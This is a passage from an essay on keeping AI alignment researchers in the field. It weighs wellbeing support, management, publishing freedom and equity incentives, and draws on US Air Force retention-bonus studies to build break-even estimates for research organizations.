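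Even so, the gain is self-reported, and people often seek help when they feel at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. The earlier participants came from effective altruism and similar circles, not specifically from AI safety. A trial that randomly made half the applicants wait a few months would give a much better estimate. Its organizers could also record who was still in the field two years later, which is the result that matters for the supply of leads.

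A grant makes the groups free, but Rethink Wellbeing has had trouble reaching people who might want them. A coach who has worked with effective altruists for nearly five years described a similar problem. A community directory lists 80 providers, but outside conferences this coach had received only about a dozen enquiries, and fewer than half led to formal coaching. If that is typical, employers would gain more by giving people time during working hours to get support than by paying for more therapists.

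People from other industries have also suggested support that is less like therapy. One described regular meetings where staff who handled the same safety problems at different companies discussed technical questions. The meetings also made the work feel less lonely.

### Bad management

Improving management probably takes the least effort per researcher, because one manager affects everyone on a team. Hazell has proposed training managers to support their staff better. 80,000 Hours would like people who have managed teams of thirty or more to join technical safety organizations, even if they have little direct experience with AI. Such people should know how to set clear expectations and follow through on routine matters, skills that some residents at Constellation found lacking in more senior people.

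There is no published evidence that better management has kept anyone in alignment. An organization could easily collect some by asking departing staff why they left and comparing turnover between its teams. An organization of thirty people would have too few departures to show much, but a funder that supports forty organizations could combine their data.

### Disagreement with the employer

Researchers who distrust their employer or can't publish their work may want to leave even if the pay is excellent. AISI promises its staff opportunities to publish and freedom to do research without product pressure. Anthropic evidently tolerates some public alarm from its staff, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there. Neither organization has shown that this freedom reduces departures, but it seems likely to help keep people like Daniel Kokotajlo, who complained of a "chilling effect"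 on publishing at OpenAI.

Equity can limit this freedom. In May 2024 it became public that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the provision and released most former employees from the agreements.

Researchers have a financial incentive to stay quiet even without such a clause. A researcher with $3 million in unvested equity will lose it if the company fires them, and its value may fall if they convince the public that the company is unsafe. Some people speak up anyway, but a company that relies on equity to keep its alignment researchers gives the people best able to notice a problem a reason not to mention it. Paying more in cash or vesting equity faster would reduce this conflict, though faster vesting also gives people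 less reason to stay.

### What bonuses have done for the US Air Force

In 2026 the Air Force offered aviators up to $50,000 a year, or $600,000 in total, to sign contracts of three to twelve years, according to Task & Purpose. It is paying partly for the commitment itself. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force announces FY26 aviation bonus* (2026) explains that contracts make it easier to predict how many people will be available.

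A 2019 RAND study compared the cost of larger bonuses with the cost of training more pilots, and concluded that bonuses were the cheaper way to keep up the number of pilots, mainly because training is so expensive. The National Interest's *The Air Force Needs More Pilots* (2023) lists RAND's estimates of training costs for fourteen aircraft, in 2018 dollars. The last column below adds a calculation of how many of every 100 people who receive $50,000 would have to stay because of it for the avoided training to cover the cost.

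| Aircraft | Cost of training one pilot | Extra pilots needed per 100 bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| C-17 (cargo) | $1.1 million | 4.6 |
| F-16 (fighter) | $5.6 million | 0.9 |
| F-35A (fighter) | $10.2 million | 0.5 |
| F-22 (fighter) | $10.9 million | 0.5 |

This leaves out the higher salaries of experienced pilots, but for fighter pilots the margin is so wide that the omission hardly matters. A new pilot also can't immediately replace an experienced one. The Air Force told Congress in 2019 that training more pilots could not solve the shortage (Breaking Defense, 2022).

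The answer is different for jobs that cost less to train for. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Special and Incentive Pays for Career Enlisted Aviators*, Tong, Mattock and Asch (2021) found that for nearly all enlisted aircrew, recruiting and training more people was cheaper than paying larger reenlistment bonuses. Training costs would have had to rise a great deal to change that. The exception was flight engineers on the CV-22, for whom the two approaches cost about the same.

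That comparison holds the size of the force constant, but not its level of experience. Tong and colleagues also found that larger reenlistment bonuses increased the proportion of experienced people, and they recommended these bonuses over another kind of special pay when a service needs more experience. Alignment has plenty of newcomers and few people who can lead, so the cheapest way to fill posts may be a poor way to get leaders.

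Much of the money spent on retention bonuses goes to people who would have stayed anyway. In *Pilot Retention Bonuses in the Air Force*, a memorandum for the Congressional Budget Office, Smith (1995) estimated that renewing the bonus programme would cost $101 million in 1996 and keep 831 extra pilots. That is about $120,000 per extra pilot, when the largest bonus was $12,000 a year, so most of the payments must have gone to pilots who weren't going to leave. Economists call such payments economic rent.

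Smith also examined a plan that paid bonuses only to groups with too few pilots. It would cost $515 million over five years instead of $595 million, and would keep 805 extra pilots in 2000 instead of 824. These projections use Navy data on how pilots respond to pay. The Air Force had opposed such plans because it thought unequal bonuses would damage morale and might make retention worse, although the Navy already used one.

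The bonus needed to keep people depends on the jobs available elsewhere. Mattock, Hosek and colleagues (2016), in *Retaining U.S. Air Force Pilots*, modelled what would happen if the major airlines hired 3,200 pilots a year instead of 1,700. The number of Air Force pilots would eventually fall by 6.3 percent, or more than 800. If civilian pay also rose faster than military pay, by 13 percentage points for pilots and 4 for other work, the fall would be 12.3 percent.

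To cancel that larger loss, the maximum bonus would have to rise from $25,000 a year to $48,500. Across all their scenarios, Mattock and colleagues found that the maximum needed to be between $38,500 and $62,500. They recommended raising the legal limit so that the Air Force could react quickly, but they did not recommend paying everyone the maximum. AI companies' demand for researchers can change faster than airlines' demand for pilots, so a bonus that an alignment nonprofit sets once and never adjusts may soon have no effect.

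RAND's more recent work is mostly about what a payment should be for. *Improving the Efficiency of the Military Compensation System* (Asch, 2025) recommends making special pay conditional on a commitment to stay. *Setting Special and Incentive Pay Policy in the U.S. Military* (Asch, Calkins and colleagues, 2026) would require each payment to have a stated purpose that determines who gets it and how much they get. It found that the extra pay for parachutists and for unpopular postings didn't meet this standard.

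Pay can also reward professional development. *Army Aviation Special and Incentive Pay Policies* examines a proposal to pay Army aviators more when they reach particular career milestones. An alignment organization could similarly give researchers a raise when they take on their first two trainees. The money would then go to people who are becoming leads, not simply to those who have been there longest.

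### A break-even sum for an alignment organization

An organization can estimate the largest bonus worth paying with one multiplication:

largest worthwhile bonus = fall in the chance of leaving × cost of a departure

Nobody has published the cost of a departure in alignment, so these figures are assumptions:

- A mid-career researcher earns $250,000 a year and does work that the organization values at $500,000.
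- The post stays empty for six months. The organization loses $250,000 of work and saves $125,000 in salary, a net loss of $125,000.
- The replacement does half as much as the previous researcher for the first six months, which costs another $125,000.
- Recruitment takes $50,000 in fees and staff time.
- A lead spends one extra day a week with the replacement for six months, or 26 days. At $3,000 a day, that is $78,000.

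The total is about $380,000. If the researcher leaves alignment altogether, a funder who cares about the whole field should add the cost of bringing in new people. In the growth model, it takes 1.37 entrants to replace someone who leaves at the end of year three. If each entrant costs $300,000 to recruit and train, that adds $411,000, for a total of about $790,000.

| Who receives the bonus | Yearly chance of leaving, without and with the bonus | Largest worthwhile bonus, employer's costs only | Largest worthwhile bonus if they would leave the field |
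|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, small effect | 10% and 8% | $7,600 | $15,800 |
| Everyone, large effect | 10% and 5% | $19,000 | $39,500 |
| People likely to leave | 50% and 30% | $76,000 | $158,000 |

A general bonus is hard to justify on these numbers. If the organization paid everyone an extra $25,000, it would have to prevent 6.6 departures a year for every 100 people to break even, which is two thirds of the departures it could expect. The same bonus for F-16 pilots would pay for itself if it kept one additional pilot for every 225 or so who received it. By this measure, alignment researchers are much cheaper to replace than fighter pilots, so the Air Force's experience is weak support for paying every researcher a bonus.

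Targeted payments look much better. If a manager knows that someone is seriously considering a job at a trading firm, even $70,000 to change their mind could be worth paying. But managers won't always guess correctly, and colleagues will notice that threatening to leave is a good way to get a raise. A bonus also has to keep lowering the chance of leaving for as long as the organization pays it. If it only delays a resignation by a year, the organization still has to pay for a replacement a year later.

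The result depends heavily on how much the researcher's work is worth. If it is worth no more than their salary, an empty post costs nothing and the cost of a departure falls to about $190,000, which halves every figure in the third column. But the estimate leaves out the effect on close colleagues, the future leads the researcher would have trained, and the possibility that the organization can't find a replacement at all. The true cost could be several times higher for someone about to become a lead, when qualified candidates are so rare that the post might stay empty for two years.

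Measures that help people work better have an advantage over bonuses because they can pay for themselves even if they prevent no departures. Suppose a research manager costs $150,000 a year and supports ten mid-career researchers, or $15,000 per researcher. If each researcher gets 5 percent more done, that is worth $25,000 per researcher. MATS fellows reported more than three times that gain, so the post would be worth funding even if their estimate were badly inflated. It also matters much less that most of the ten would have stayed anyway, since they get more done too.

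### When it is better to let someone go

Bonuses tend to keep the wrong people. An extra $20,000 won't keep an excellent researcher whose other offer pays $300,000 more, but it may well keep someone whose best alternative is only slightly better than their current job. Long contracts have a similar weakness because they appeal most to people who were already planning to stay.

Some researchers should leave. Those who have lost interest in alignment, or were never suited to the work, may stay for the money, taking up supervision that a more promising junior could use and losing years they could have spent in a career that suited them. Before offering someone a bonus, a manager could ask whether they would hire that person again today. If not, helping them find a different role is kinder and probably cheaper. That role may still be in the field, since some researchers become research managers.

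Alignment can lose out when an employer retains a researcher, even a very good one. If OpenAI had persuaded Beth Barnes to stay in 2022, METR might not exist. A funder that wants more leads should therefore be wary of paying people to stay at a particular organization. Support that researchers can take to another alignment employer, such as a personal grant or access to therapy, helps them stay in the field without tying them to a job they have outgrown.
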